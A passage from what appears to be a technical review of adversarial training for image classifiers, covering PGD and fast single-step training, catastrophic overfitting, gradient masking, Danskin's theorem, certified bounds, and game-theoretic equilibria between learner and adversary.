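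The strongest attack on MNIST used 100 steps and 20 random restarts. It lowered accuracy by 3.9 points more than a single run of 40 steps did, even though the maxima had looked similar. An attack with restarts succeeds if any run changes the predicted label, so small differences in loss matter for images close to the decision boundary. As with the kernel machines, all these accuracies are upper estimates.

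On MNIST, the network's accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker's limit rose slightly above the 0.3 used in training. But the network kept good accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, which it had not trained on, even when the changes were large enough to confuse a person.

### Why larger networks do better

Even the lowest worst-case loss a model can reach may be high. An SVM always reaches the lowest worst-case loss possible for a linear classifier, but that loss stays above zero if no flat boundary separates the boxes around the training points. A network can bend its boundary around the boxes. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted that, in principle, a network with one hidden layer and enough units can keep its output constant near each training point and still give different points different outputs, which a linear model can't do.

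Bending the boundary requires capacity, which is roughly the range of functions a network can represent. Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny MNIST network and kept doubling its size. The small versions learned to classify clean digits with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same digit for every image. Larger networks had lower worst-case loss after training. For their main CIFAR-10 results, Mądry and colleagues used a network with layers ten times as wide as in the original design.

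A larger network doesn't make up for a weak attack during training. With a large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples fitted those particular examples and had no resistance to PGD. FGSM was a reasonable substitute for PGD when ε was small, because the loss was often close enough to linear for both to find nearly the same changes.

### Reusing gradients

PGD training takes a lot of computation, so researchers looked for ways to reduce it, several of which are still in use. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) computes the gradients for both the weights θ and the input in one backward pass, then updates θ and the input changes δ at the same time. It repeats this m times on the same batch, so that δ can build up over several steps while the weights keep improving.

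Every gradient pass now updates the weights, whereas PGD training uses k passes for the attack before each update. With m = 8 and an eighth as many passes through the data, training takes about as much computation as ordinary training. However, δ is always slightly out of date, because each of its steps uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update.

Shafahi and colleagues report that their method trains 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods, with robustness comparable to PGD training on CIFAR-10. They also trained a network on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, in two days on four graphics processors. It kept 40% accuracy under PGD attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses this method for all its adversarially trained models.

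*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* also covers YOPO, a related method that reduces the computation needed for the attack itself. Because the change δ enters the network only through the first layer, YOPO computes the gradient through the later layers once, holds it fixed, and takes several attack steps that recompute only the first layer's part of the gradient.

### One step from a random start

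*Fast is better than free* (2020) returned to single-step training but started from a random point in the box, as PGD does. It then takes one FGSM step and projects the result. This needs two gradient passes per batch, and the trained networks were about as robust as those trained with PGD.

| Training method | Gradient passes per weight update |
|---|---|
| ordinary training | 1 |
| reused gradients ("free" training) | 1 |
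| one step from a random start | 2 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 8 |
| PGD with 10 steps | 11 |

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start helps because it makes the final change shorter on average, not because it makes the adversarial examples more varied. The linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate for short changes.

If ε is 8/255, plain FGSM changes every pixel by 8/255. With a random start and a step of 10/255, about five pixels in eight end up at the limit in the direction of the gradient. The others start too far on the opposite side to reach it, and end up between 2/255 and 8/255 from their original values. If the gradient's signs don't depend on the starting point, the ℓ2 length of the change is typically about 11% less than with plain FGSM.

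Single-step training is less robust than multi-step training when ε is large. At 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 22.2% accuracy under a strong PGD attack for the single-step method, compared with 30.7% for training with a ten-step attack. Single-step training can also suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD suddenly falls to zero within a few passes through the data. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes these methods as efficient but prone to this failure.

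Many newer versions try to make the single step more reliable. *SORA* (2026) surveys methods that use larger random noise and leave out the projection, choose a separate step size for each example, or start from changes found earlier in training. Reusing earlier changes gives a better starting point, but *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) points out that it takes more memory. At four bytes per number, storing one change per image would take about 600 megabytes for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and more than 700 gigabytes for the 1.28 million ImageNet training images at a common resolution.

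### Averaging the weights

SGD never settles completely, because each batch pulls the weights in a slightly different direction, and the changing attacks add to this noise. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the parameters, θ̄, which follows the first one slowly. After each update of θ, a typical rule is

θ̄ ← 0.999 θ̄ + 0.001 θ

The average θ̄ covers roughly the last thousand updates, and the finished classifier uses it instead of θ. This needs no extra gradient passes, only memory for a second copy of the weights. Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky analysed such averaging for stochastic gradient methods in 1992, long before it was used in adversarial training. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* combines an automatic form of weight averaging with single-step training and a penalty on rapid changes in the network's output.

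### What researchers change now

The basic 2017 recipe is still the usual starting point. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) train with SGD for 100 epochs, using ten PGD steps of size ε/4 and a perturbation limit ε of 8/255. They chose these settings to match earlier work. They also compare TRADES, an established alternative that adds a separate loss on clean examples. Other methods they cite vary the attack strength by example or class.

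Their own change is to insert a small module into the network that rescales the outputs of a late layer, called its activations. The module has two modes, one that dampens the signals an attack exploits and one that amplifies them. The network is trained to do well in the first mode and badly in the second, and the finished classifier uses only the first. On CIFAR-10, the module raised a small network's accuracy under a demanding set of attacks from 44.3% to 47.3%.

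*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a ten-step attack but replaces SGD in the outer minimisation with Muon, an optimiser that had recently done well in training large models. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts each update to have about the same strength in every direction of that matrix, which prevents a few directions from growing much faster than the rest.

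The best optimiser depends on the network and the data. On CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues trained against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. With a small network, SGD reached 40.4%, Muon 39.3% and AdamW, another popular optimiser, 36.5%. Muon did best on a larger network of the same general kind. But SGD did better than Muon on ImageNet, and Yan and colleagues suspect that Muon is sensitive to the learning rate at that scale.

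## Which guarantees are lost without convexity, and can they be recovered?

Training a linear SVM against a norm ball gives the exact worst-case loss on every example and a classifier that no other linear classifier beats. It also guarantees that no allowed attack on the training examples can raise their average loss above the computed worst case. A neural network trained with PGD has none of these guarantees. Researchers have recovered weaker versions of some of them by changing the objective.

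### Finding the worst attack is NP-hard

Verifying a network on an image means proving that no allowed change to the image alters the label the network gives it. Katz et al. proved in 2017 that this is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and März (2023) also gives a proof in *Robust Optimization for Adversarial Deep Learning*. An algorithm that verified every such network in polynomial time could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

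One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". A small network can encode the whole question. It has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and its score is the sum of three parts:

- for each clause, a ReLU that outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds (for the clause above, max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃))
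- for each variable, 1 − |2xⱼ − 1|, which is zero only when xⱼ is 0 or 1
- the constant −0.5

Every input starts at 0.5, where the score is positive, and the adversary can change each one by up to 0.5. If some 0/1 assignment satisfies every clause, the adversary can move the inputs to those values, and the score falls to −0.5. If none does, at least one clause term equals 1 at every 0/1 assignment. Moving an input a distance d away from 0 or 1 lowers that term by at most d but adds 2d to the input's own term, so the score never falls below 0.5. The adversary can therefore flip the label exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

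NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. Complete verifiers, which always reach an exact answer given enough time, split each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative into two linear cases, so 20 such units give about a million combinations. März considers exact methods hardly applicable to networks of the size now in use.

### What a failed attack shows

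An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training can reduce this bound by making the network more robust, or by making the attack worse at finding harmful changes. In the second case, called gradient masking, harmful changes still exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them.

Suppose a network trained with the logistic loss gives a positive example a score of 0.4, and we multiply all the network's scores by 1,000. No predicted label changes, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the gradient of the loss at that example is now proportional to e⁻⁴⁰⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. FGSM uses the sign of this gradient, so it leaves the input unchanged and the network appears immune. An attacker can still expose the network's vulnerability by following the gradient of the score instead of the loss.

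Mądry and colleagues found masking in a wide CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on FGSM examples.

| Attack on the FGSM-trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 90.3% |
| FGSM | 95.1% |
| PGD examples from a separate, ordinarily trained network | 56.5% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 0.0% |

Attacking the network with FGSM made it more accurate, because it had learned during training to recognise the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces. PGD examples computed on another network did far more damage, although the attacker never used the target network's gradients. This is a typical symptom of gradient masking, since an attacker with access to those gradients should do at least as well as one without it.

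Masking misled many researchers. Maini and colleagues recount that, shortly after reviewing ended for a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, Anish Athalye and co-workers used stronger variants of PGD to defeat many of the submitted defences. PGD training withstood these attacks.

### The collapse of single-step training

With single-step methods, the same failure can appear suddenly during training, which is called catastrophic overfitting. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter found in *Fast is better than free* that accuracy under PGD then drops to 0% even on the training images. The network has overfitted to the attack, whereas in ordinary overfitting it does well on its training images and badly on new ones. Starting FGSM from the unaltered image or taking too large a step can trigger the collapse, and some learning-rate schedules and longer training make it more likely. They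 suggest measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopping training when it falls.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, FGSM training without such a check ended at 0.00% accuracy under attack, while training with a ten-step attack reached 50.48%. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start only delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10, from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

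Researchers disagree about why random starts help. One explanation is that they shorten the perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. This fits the finding that a large enough step causes a collapse even with a random start. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that random starts help the network recover once a collapse has begun. It tests this by removing the random start and running PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapses. Robustness broke down several times but recovered each time, whereas ordinary single-step training with random starts collapsed after around 15,000 batches. The experiment shows that a random start isn't necessary, but it doesn't rule out that shorter perturbations make collapses rarer.

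A linear classifier can't fail in this way under an ℓ∞ attack, because one step along the signs of the weights is already the worst possible change.

### Danskin's theorem

*Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) notes that the gradient of the worst-case loss is hard to evaluate directly because the worst change depends on θ. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which the learner can ignore this dependence when computing the gradient.

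Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one example after the change δ, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over δ in S. The theorem requires S to be closed and bounded, g to be differentiable in θ for every δ, and this gradient to be continuous in θ and δ together. Then the slope of φ in any direction h is

φ′(θ; h) = max over all worst changes δ\* of h·∇g(θ, δ\*)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. If there is only one worst change, φ is differentiable and its gradient is simply ∇g(θ, δ\*). The usual update in adversarial training is then a true gradient step on the worst-case loss.

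A linear SVM meets these conditions almost everywhere. Under an ℓ2 attack, there is a single worst change if w is not zero and the worst-case margin is below 1. If that margin is above 1, every change gives zero loss and a zero gradient, so ties don't matter. Under an ℓ∞ attack, a weight of exactly zero creates a tie, because changing that coordinate doesn't affect the loss. Random weights would almost never be exactly zero, but ℓ∞ training tends to produce zero weights, so ties do occur in training.

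Convexity makes those ties manageable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states a version of the theorem for functions that are convex in θ and continuous in δ, with S again closed and bounded. It doesn't require differentiability, so it covers the kink in the hinge loss. Any worst change then yields a subgradient of φ, which is a vector v satisfying

φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) + v·(θ′ − θ) for every θ′

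If θ′ has a lower worst-case loss than θ, then v·(θ′ − θ) is negative, so a small enough step against v brings the learner closer to θ′. With suitably shrinking steps, the learner approaches the global minimum. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) uses this argument for a worst-case hinge loss in a different setting, where people change their features to get a favourable decision and the learner doesn't know what those changes cost them.

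### Why the usual step can raise the worst-case loss

A step can move the parameters closer to a better θ′ and still raise the worst-case loss. For example, with two parameters and the loss θ₁ + 2δθ₂, where δ lies between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is θ₁ + 2|θ₂|. At θ = (0, 0), every δ gives the same loss, so the attack may return δ = 1, where the gradient is (1, 2). A step with learning rate 0.1 then leads to (−0.1, −0.2). The worst case there is δ = −1, so the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.3. With a smaller learning rate, it still rises, but by less.

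This toy loss is convex, so the step still makes progress in one sense. It reduces the learner's distance from (−1, 0), where the worst-case loss is −1, from 1 to 0.92. A neural network's loss isn't convex in θ, so this kind of progress is no longer guaranteed.

Mądry and colleagues had stated a corollary of Danskin's theorem that would rule such cases out. Under this corollary, stepping against the gradient at any worst change lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient is not zero. They show that the slope along the gradient is positive and conclude that the slope in the opposite direction is negative. This doesn't follow when several changes tie for worst. In the example, the slope is 5 along (1, 2) and 3 along (−1, −2), so the loss rises in both directions.

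*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) disproved the corollary with a counterexample. Volkan Cevher, a co-author, gives a simple one in his talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. He uses the loss θδ with δ in the same interval, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, the gradient for δ = 1 is 1, but any step against it raises the worst-case loss, which is already at its minimum.

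Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near ties cause the same problem. If θ₂ is 0.01 instead of 0, the worst change is unique and Danskin's theorem applies. A tiny step lowers the worst-case loss, but any learning rate above about 0.013 raises it, and a rate of 0.1 increases it from 0.02 to 0.28. Near ties seem common, because attacks from different random starts tend to end far apart at similar losses.

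Danskin's Descent Direction, the remedy proposed by Latorre and colleagues, uses several attacks on the same training example. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, it looks for the best weighted average of the gradients at those attacks, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The best average is the shortest one. In the example with δ = 1 and δ = −1, the gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and their shortest average is (1, 0). A step in the opposite direction lowers the loss for both attacks.

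On CIFAR-10, this method raised robustness faster than PGD training early in training, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's outputs using each batch's statistics). But PGD training of ReLU networks with batch normalisation still performed better, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why. The error in the corollary therefore removes a justification for PGD training but doesn't show that it works badly.

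PGD also violates the theorem's requirement of an exact maximum, because it usually finds only an approximate one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a poor maximum can give the learner a zero gradient. With a hinge loss, an attack may stop where the margin is still above 1, so the example contributes no gradient even if another allowed change would make the model misclassify it. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of Danskin's theorem for approximate maximisers, but it assumes a continuously differentiable function, which a ReLU network isn't. PGD also gives no bound on how far its result is from the maximum.

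Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both gaps but argued that training almost never lands on a ReLU's kink. They also argued that a local maximum is still the worst change within some smaller region, so a training step that uses it makes progress against an adversary confined to that region. Their best evidence was that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training. This shows that the network became more robust to PGD, but not that the true worst-case loss fell.

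### What convergence theory covers

Convergence proofs exist for min-max problems that are not convex for the learner, provided the adversary's problem is concave. Zhang, Xu and So (2026) established how many gradient evaluations such problems need when the objective is smooth, in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*. Their algorithm updates the learner and the adversary together, using at most three gradient evaluations per iteration, and they prove that no method in a broad class of gradient methods can improve on its rates.

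The table gives those rates for a tolerance τ, which limits how much slope may remain at the end. The last column ignores constants.

| Goal | Evaluations grow like | At τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| a nearly flat point of a smoothed worst-case loss | τ⁻³ | 1,000,000 |
| nearly no first-order gain left for either player | τ^(−5/2) | 100,000 |
| either goal, if the adversary's problem is strongly concave | τ⁻² | 10,000 |

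An objective is strongly concave if it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The smaller this amount, the larger the constant in the last row.

These results apply to an adversary who changes how much weight each example or group of examples gets, because the expected loss is linear in the weights and therefore concave. They don't cover changes to the inputs of a neural network, where the adversary's problem has many separate maxima. Even where they apply, they guarantee only a point where the loss is nearly flat, which may have a much higher worst-case loss than the best parameters.

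In *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, Haldar and Song (2023) let a second network produce the attacks and bound the convergence of the adversarial loss as the number of training examples grows. Their result concerns the solution of the game between the two networks, but they do not establish whether training finds that solution.

### Minimising an upper bound instead

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss found by an attack. If the bound is small, the worst-case loss is also small, even when it is hard to compute exactly.

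Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to get such a bound. It starts with the lowest and highest values each pixel can take, uses them to compute bounds on each unit in the next layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. Subtracting the upper bound on each wrong class's score from the lower bound on the right class's score gives a lower bound on the margin, and the loss at that margin is the upper bound.

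The intervals are often too wide, because they ignore that all units depend on the same input. Take the score

max(0, x + 2) − max(0, x + 1)

for x between −1 and 1. It always equals 1. But the first unit ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2, so the interval for the score runs from −1 to 3. The bound combines the first unit's value at x = −1 with the second unit's value at x = 1, and it can't certify a network that is perfectly safe.

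Eric Wong and Zico Kolter (2018) obtained tighter bounds by linear programming. Suppose the input z to a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. They replace the exact output max(0, z) with any value h that satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. If z ranges from −1 to 1, for example, h may lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5 when z is 0. All the constraints are now linear, so a linear programme can find the lowest margin they allow. In the example with two units, neither unit's input is ever negative, so both units are exactly linear and the programme returns the correct value of 1.

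Solving a linear programme for every image at every training step would take too long. Wong and Kolter therefore use the dual, as Globerson and Roweis did for deleted features. Every feasible choice of dual variables gives a valid lower bound on the margin, so they don't need to find the best one. They set the variables by a formula that takes one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. They then train the weights to improve the bound by backpropagating through this calculation. Their network for handwritten digits had a certified error below 5.8% when each pixel could change by up to 0.1.

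Certified error at that limit is now about 1.5%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports the following accuracies, in per cent. The columns marked "attacked" give accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and limit per pixel | Adversarial training: clean | Attacked | Certified training: clean | Attacked | Certified |
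|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4 | 93.8 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7 | 72.4 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8 | 33.2 | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |

True robust accuracy lies between the certified figure and the figure under attack. For the certified CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the two differ by less than one percentage point, so we know its robust accuracy almost exactly. For the adversarially trained networks, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Those networks may still be robust, but the only evidence for it is that attacks failed. Obtaining the certificate at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by about 20 points.

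These are the best certified results for ReLU networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a specially designed network called SortNet reaches a higher certified accuracy of 40.4%. Its output cannot change by more than its input does, which makes a certificate easy to compute.

Melis and colleagues note that training with tighter linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with intervals. They cite two explanations. Nikola Jovanović and co-workers found that tighter relaxations make the objective discontinuous and harder to optimise. Mao and co-workers showed that interval training also changes the network so that intervals become accurate for it. In the example, the learner could replace the two units with the constant 1, for which the interval is exact. The looseness of a bound on an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to its looseness after training.

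Pure interval training goes too far, though, and forces the network to be simpler than it needs to be. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it reaches only 67.5% clean and 56.0% certified accuracy. Newer methods mix the two kinds of training, for instance by minimising

(1 − α) × (loss on a PGD example) + α × (interval bound)

with a small α. Melis and colleagues change the PGD term. An adversarially trained network acts as a teacher, and the new network has to match the teacher's predictions for the clean image even when its own input is under attack. On TinyImageNet, lowering α raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, and at first certified accuracy too, but below a certain point certification collapsed.

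The mixed objective lies between a lower and an upper bound, so its value no longer certifies anything. A separate verifier provides the certificate after training, by combining linear bounds with splitting into cases. Verification is feasible because the interval term has kept the network easy to analyse.

### Charging the adversary for distance

Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi took another route in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. They removed the hard limit on the change and charged the adversary for distance instead. For each example, the adversary solves

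maximise over x′: L(θ, x′, y) − (λ/2)‖x′ − x‖₂²

where λ is a fixed price. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most K for each unit of distance. If λ is larger than K, the penalty curves downwards more strongly than the loss can ever curve upwards, so the whole expression is strongly concave in x′. It then has a single maximum, and ordinary gradient ascent finds it quickly.

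This also fixes the learner's step, because the worst change is now unique. Danskin's theorem therefore gives the correct gradient if the loss is also smooth in θ. Stochastic gradient descent then approaches a point where the gradient of the penalised loss is close to zero, though this point may not be the global minimum.

The guarantee uses the same duality as the Wasserstein SVM. Consider any distribution that the adversary can reach from the training data by moving probability, where half the squared distance moved is at most ρ on average. The expected loss under that distribution is at most

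λρ + the average of the adversary's maxima over the training examples

The bound holds for every θ and every ρ, and the learner can compute it after training.

The bound is tight only for small changes. At the adversary's best point, the distance from x equals the slope of the loss divided by λ. Suppose the loss along some direction is 1 + sin(2t), where t is the distance moved. The slope is at most 2 and K is 4, so with λ above 4 the adversary never moves further than 0.5. At λ = 5 it moves 0.32 and raises the loss from 1 to 1.60, and the bound is exact for that amount of movement. The loss reaches its maximum of 2 at t = 0.79, but the bound for a budget of that size is 2.88. Lowering λ would allow longer moves, but below 4 the adversary's problem may no longer be concave.

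The budget also limits the average movement, so the bound doesn't certify any single image. ReLU networks don't qualify because their gradients jump at the kinks, and Sinha and co-workers therefore used smooth activations. K is hard to compute for a deep network, and safe estimates can be very large because they multiply the effects of all the layers. A learner who wants the full guarantee has to set λ above such an estimate, which further shrinks the changes the adversary considers.

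## Do the classifier and the adversary reach an equilibrium?

In the min-max problem, the learner chooses a classifier and the adversary then attacks it, knowing what it is. Reversing the order gives a max-min problem, in which the adversary chooses its changes before the learner chooses a classifier. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the min-max value is at least as large as the max-min value. The difference between the two is the duality gap.

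A classifier and an attack form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. If an equilibrium exists, the gap is zero, because either player could move first without losing anything. The classifier then minimises the worst-case loss and is also the best one for the data altered by that attack.

### A game with two classifiers

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example on a line. Half the data are negative examples at 0, and the other half are positive examples split equally between −1 and 1. The adversary can move each example by up to 1. The learner has only two classifiers. "Left" predicts the positive class below −0.5, and "right" predicts it above 0.5.

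The adversary moves all the positive examples to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong. It only has to choose where to move the negative examples.

| Negative examples move to | Error of "left" | Error of "right" | Error if the learner tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| −1 or 1, with equal probability | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If the learner commits to one classifier, the adversary can cause an error of 100%. If the adversary commits to one destination, the learner can limit the error to 50%. When both players randomise, the error is 75% whichever player moves first, and neither can improve on it. This equilibrium holds only if the adversary knows the learner's probabilities but not which classifier the learner has drawn.

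The example also depends on the learner having only a few classifiers to choose from. A classifier that always predicts the negative class has an error of 50% under every attack. The adversary can guarantee an error of 50% against any classifier by moving all the examples to 0. Adding the always-negative classifier to the learner's options therefore produces an equilibrium in which neither side randomises.

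### When the minimax theorem applies

By classical minimax theorems, the gap is zero if the objective is convex in the learner's choice and concave in the adversary's, and some technical conditions hold. The SVM objective is convex for the learner but not concave for an adversary who moves points. Suppose a positive example has margin 1 and the classifier's weight is 2. Moving the example by 0.5 in the harmful direction raises its hinge loss from 0 to 1, and moving it by 0.5 the other way leaves the loss at 0. If the loss were concave, it would be at least the average of these two values, 0.5, when the example stays put, but it is 0.

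The problem disappears if, for each example, the adversary chooses a probability distribution over destinations within the allowed distance. Expected loss is linear in that distribution. For instance, a half-and-half mixture of the two moves above has an expected loss of 0.5. A linear function is concave, so the theorem can apply.

As with the ∞-Wasserstein ball, spreading its attacks over a distribution gives the adversary no extra power against a fixed classifier, so the min-max value stays the same and only the max-min value can rise. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* that the adversary's best distribution therefore collapses to a single point. They add a reward for spreading out so that the network trains on more varied attacks.

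Meunier and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for an ordinary, non-random classifier if these conditions hold:

- the set of allowed parameters is convex, and the loss is convex in the parameters
- the loss lies between zero and some fixed bound
- the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input, which means that its value at a point is never below the limit of its values nearby

The hinge loss is continuous but has no upper bound, so an SVM qualifies only if the inputs and parameters are bounded. If the parameter set is also closed, the learner's minimum exists and the players have an exact equilibrium.

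### Randomised classifiers

Neural networks do not satisfy the convexity condition. Meunier and colleagues remove the need for it by letting the learner randomise too, choosing a distribution over classifiers. The expected loss is then linear in each player's distribution, and the gap is zero for any loss that satisfies the other two conditions, including a count of errors. The players can always get as close to an equilibrium as they like, but an exact one requires further conditions on the parameters.

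The theorem doesn't show how to find the best distribution. For a fixed list of L classifiers with losses between 0 and 1, choosing the probabilities is a convex problem. After T steps, a simple algorithm comes within 2√(L/T) of the best worst-case loss, plus a term for imperfect attacks. With four classifiers, reducing the first term to 0.05 takes 6,400 steps. But each step needs a near-worst-case attack on the whole mixture, which is usually NP-hard to find. In tests on CIFAR-10, mixtures of networks were just over one percentage point more robust than a single adversarially trained network, and training two networks this way took about four times as long as training one.

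Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, made a stronger case for randomising, but in a different model. They consider two classes, measure loss by counting errors, and let the learner choose almost any classifier. Their adversary incurs a small penalty, either for the share of points it moves or for the average distance it moves them. They prove that this game has no equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

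Suppose the adversary is penalised for each point it moves. It then moves only the points it can push across the boundary. After the attack, the strip just inside the positive region contains no positive examples, so the learner should relabel that strip as negative. The old attack is then no longer the best one, so the adversary changes it. Without the penalty, the adversary loses nothing by pushing every point towards the boundary, including those that can't cross it. If the data form two overlapping bell curves, the boundary can then stay where it was, which gives an equilibrium that Pinot and colleagues call trivial.

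They conclude that no deterministic classifier can be optimal against every attack. That is true of attacks the adversary fixes in advance, but a learner who has to move first may still have a best deterministic classifier. More usefully, they show that randomising between any classifier and the best reply to its optimal attack lowers the worst-case objective, provided the original classifier is used with high enough probability.

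In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the defender used an adversarially trained network with probability 0.8 and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, with probability 0.2. The mixture's reported accuracy under a PGD attack was 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. If the first network is as robust as the one in the comparison, 55% must be too high. An attacker who targeted only the first network would reduce the mixture's accuracy to at most 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 54%, even if the second network never made a mistake.

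### Alternating play can go in circles

Training may never reach an equilibrium even when one exists. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) shows this for a linear SVM with a squared penalty and no constant b. Each feature has mean μ for positive examples and −μ for negative ones, and the features are independent given the label. An ℓ∞ adversary can change every feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if |μ| is at most ε, because the adversary can then cancel or reverse its average relationship with the label.

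Suppose μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, and the classifier gives the feature a positive weight. The adversary shifts the feature's mean for positive examples to −0.01. The learner retrains fully on the altered data and gives the feature a negative weight. The adversary then adds ε instead of subtracting it, which makes the mean 0.03, and the next classifier gives the feature a positive weight again. If there are enough such features and the penalty is strong enough, the weights never converge.

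At the equilibrium, the adversary shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its mean. The feature then carries no information on average, so the learner gives it zero weight. Changing the feature then has no effect on the loss, so the adversary has no reason to do anything else. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has this same classifier, which gives zero weight to all non-robust features.

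A similar argument gives an equilibrium for any linear SVM against a norm ball, as long as the worst-case problem has a minimum. At the minimum, the slopes of the terms in the worst-case objective sum to zero. Where ‖w‖∗ has a kink, several slopes are possible, and each corresponds to a change the adversary is allowed to make to the data. If the adversary picks the changes whose slopes make the sum zero, the robust classifier is also optimal for the altered data. The SVM therefore has an equilibrium without randomisation, even though the standard minimax theorem doesn't apply.

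As a remedy, Balcan and colleagues propose putting the formula for the worst change into the objective and minimising the result directly. This is the convex problem that earlier work on robust SVMs had solved. Balcan and colleagues tested direct minimisation on artificial data with one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak, non-robust features. Alternating play produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Direct minimisation gave 70% on both, which is what the one robust feature allows.

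The failure depends on how many gradient steps the learner takes after each attack. In a test on telling handwritten zeros from ones, the two methods were about equally robust when the learner took one step. The robust accuracy of alternating play fell by 10 points with two steps and by almost 20 with three. This fits Danskin's theorem, since a single step with the attack held fixed is normally a step on the worst-case objective itself. Standard adversarial training also takes one step per attack, so the result is evidence against fitting each batch of attacks too closely, not proof that the usual method fails.

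*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) makes a similar connection for deep networks. It attributes robust overfitting, in which a network becomes less robust on new data late in training, to the network memorising non-robust features. It notes that earlier equilibrium theory covers only toy models.

### Robustness as a shorter boundary

With no restriction on the classifier, the worst-case problem has a geometric form. A two-class classifier is then just a region A of the input space where it predicts the positive class. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, show that

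worst-case error = ordinary error + ε × Per(A)

where ε × Per(A) is the probability that an example is correctly classified but lies within ε of the other region. Those are exactly the examples the adversary can flip. Dividing by ε turns the probability of landing in a thin strip into a kind of perimeter, which counts the boundary more heavily where data are dense.

Suppose the data are spread evenly over a square of side 10, with the positive examples inside a disc of radius 2. A classifier that predicts positive inside the disc and negative outside it makes no ordinary errors. With ε = 0.1, the strip around its boundary is 0.2 wide and about 12.6 long, so the worst-case error is the strip's share of the square, 2.5%. A boundary twice as long would expose about 5% of the data to attack.

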